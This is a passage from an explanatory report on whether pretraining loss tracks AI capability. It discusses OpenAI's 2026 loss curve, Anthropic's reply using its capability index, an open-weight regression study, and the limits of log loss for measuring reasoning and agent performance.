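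Hurwitz and colleagues also describe a failure on text. Language models give unpredictable estimates of the compression-based distance between two texts, even though they are among the best text compressors. Researchers calculate this distance by compressing the two texts joined together, and the models probably fail because two unrelated texts joined together look unlike anything in their training data.

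### OpenAI's loss curve

Developers have long used held-out loss to monitor training, but the leading companies rarely publish it. OpenAI published its own in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. On this view, progress in compression is the best way to track progress in AI.

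The measure is log-perplexity, or average log loss per token, which OpenAI calculates for base models before reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for later models. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

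In bits, the loss fell from 1.43 per token to 1.10, equivalent to raising the probability given to every correct token from 0.37 to 0.47. This seems a small change for such a large difference in ability, partly because some of the loss is unavoidable. Even a perfect predictor could not determine which of several equally good variable names a programmer will choose. If the unavoidable part is 0.6 nats per token, going from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.7, the same step removes two fifths. Nobody knows the true figure, so regret against the true source cannot be calculated from the published losses.

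Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures give the loss of 13 base models on one fixed held-out set from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The earlier rate combines one quick improvement with a long flat stretch. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw suggests a simple explanation for the sudden change, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once in a new model in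 about March 2026. If so, the bend in the curve could reflect the timing of one company's projects more than the general pace of research. gw does not claim to be certain, but treats this as the default explanation unless a better one is found.

Some of the change could also come from the measurement. OpenAI switched tokenizers, the rules that split text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether it adjusted its figures for this. Suppose one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 nats per token, for a total of 900. A second model has the same total loss but splits the file into 950 tokens, so its average is 0.947. It looks about 5% worse, although it compresses the file equally well. Greene's bits per byte avoid this problem. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. The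 blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small.

### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published a loss curve for Anthropic's models too. But he pointed out that it does not include anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

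His examples compare OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The table uses the figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Model | Pretraining loss, in nats per token | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

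OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Their losses were nearly the same as GPT-4o's, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, which was mainly an advance in pretraining, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that rate, the difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would predict a gain of less than one point. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal losses, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

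OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so, as oaoage notes, one can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their values. A loss of 0.9 might be harder to reach on one company's files than on the other's.

The index adapts a public index by the research group Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it uses item response theory to place models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. In a simple version of this theory, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability, 73% on one that is one unit easier, and 88% on one that is two units easier. But the size of a unit comes from the statistical model, so a gain of ten points need not mean the same thing at 130 as at 150. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks as much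 as loss depends on the choice of text.

Epoch AI's results suggest that recent gains are uneven. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. The acceleration in OpenAI's loss came almost two years later. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which is based on the benchmark WeirdML V2. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, some of the rise in the index since 2024 reflects skill at the kinds of tasks developers trained for.

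Open-weight models allow a more systematic comparison, because outsiders can measure their losses. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) covers 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from this loss and the model's release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

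If two models have equal loss but were released a year apart, the formula predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year in the era of reasoning models, so capability at fixed loss improved about 52% as fast as the frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

One criticism of OpenAI's test data is that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov used nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous, all from after the models' training data ended. The result was almost the same for each group.

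The 52% attributed to release date covers everything apart from loss that changed over time, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better training examples and perhaps greater familiarity with the benchmarks. The sample is only nineteen models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models. Still, it makes both extreme positions hard to maintain for open-weight models. Loss is closely related to capability, but someone who measured only loss would miss about half of the recent progress.

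In the same exchange, Pachocki says he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, while Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning and reasoning add

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, even when it is wrong. Suppose a difficult question appears 100 times on the internet, followed by the right answer 30 times and by the same wrong answer 70 times. A model minimizes its loss on this question by giving the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7, for an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 4.66 bits. The second model is more useful despite its higher loss, and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers would train a model towards it.

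A network performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, but a model can do more computation at run time by first writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. This lets it keep partial results in its context and solve longer problems. The usual measurement of loss does not allow these steps, because the model has to predict each token of an existing text directly from the tokens before it. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

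This limit comes from how the loss is measured, not from log loss. A researcher could let a model reason privately before each prediction and then score its probabilities. This would be a different and much slower predictor, but it might have a lower loss. The published figures compare models that are allowed only one pass per token.

Log loss also depends on confidence, whereas many benchmarks only count right answers. For example, two models might answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so its preferred answer is always right, but it loses 0.74 bits per question. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 90 questions and 0.4 on the other ten, so it gets ten questions wrong but loses an average of only 0.15 bits per question. The second model is better for a forecaster who has to quote odds, while the first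 would score higher on an exam.

A model can even have infinite loss and still be capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z and so assigns probability zero to any text containing it. Real models don't do this, but oaoage reports a related objection by Kaplan that changes to the training setup or test format can change the loss. Loss comparisons are therefore most reliable between models that one developer trained in similar ways.

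Low prediction loss guarantees even less about how well an agent will perform, because the agent's actions affect what it observes. A model that accurately predicts a programmer's next line of code may still be bad at choosing a change, running the tests and recovering when they fail. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the consequences of its own choices, which a fixed text does not contain.

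### One body of text and many sources

A universal predictor has low regret against every computable predictor on every sequence, but a held-out loss is an average over one collection of data, in which each kind of text counts in proportion to its length. Such an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem. If one model gives these answers a probability of 1% and another gives them 90%, the better model's loss is 4.5 nats lower on each answer. Its average loss over the whole collection is only 0.00045 nats lower, which is less than a quarter of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

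*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a benchmark that measures how well language models fit 546 separate domains of text. Reporting domains separately helps show where a model is weak, but a higher loss on one text does not prove that the model is a worse predictor of it. In Greene's test, the largest Qwen3 model had a loss of 0.60 bits per byte on news and 1.87 on *Finnegans Wake*, but Joyce's invented language may contain more information per byte.

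Comparing the model with another compressor on the same text removes some of this ambiguity. The model's file is about a quarter the size of zstd's for the news, but more than half the size for the novel. Its advantage over a simple compressor is therefore much smaller on unusual English, even though the novel dates from 1939 and may well have been in the model's training data.

Within ordinary human writing, though, a model's loss on one collection can be a reasonable guide to its loss on others. Ivanov found that losses on the three groups of data were strongly correlated across the 19 models, as were losses on individual datasets, though not always as strongly. A model that predicts web pages better than other models usually predicts code better too. This may be partly because developers train their models on similar mixtures of data, which include both.

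The correlation may not extend to data that developers have no reason to include. Pachocki's and Kaplan's loss figures come from code, and Ivanov's from web text, code and miscellaneous pretraining data. None of these sources includes the output of random programs, and Yoran and colleagues found almost no transfer from such data to real data. To test for breadth, researchers would have to measure current models on many kinds of new data, compare them with a strong specialised predictor on each, and report the worst results along with the average.
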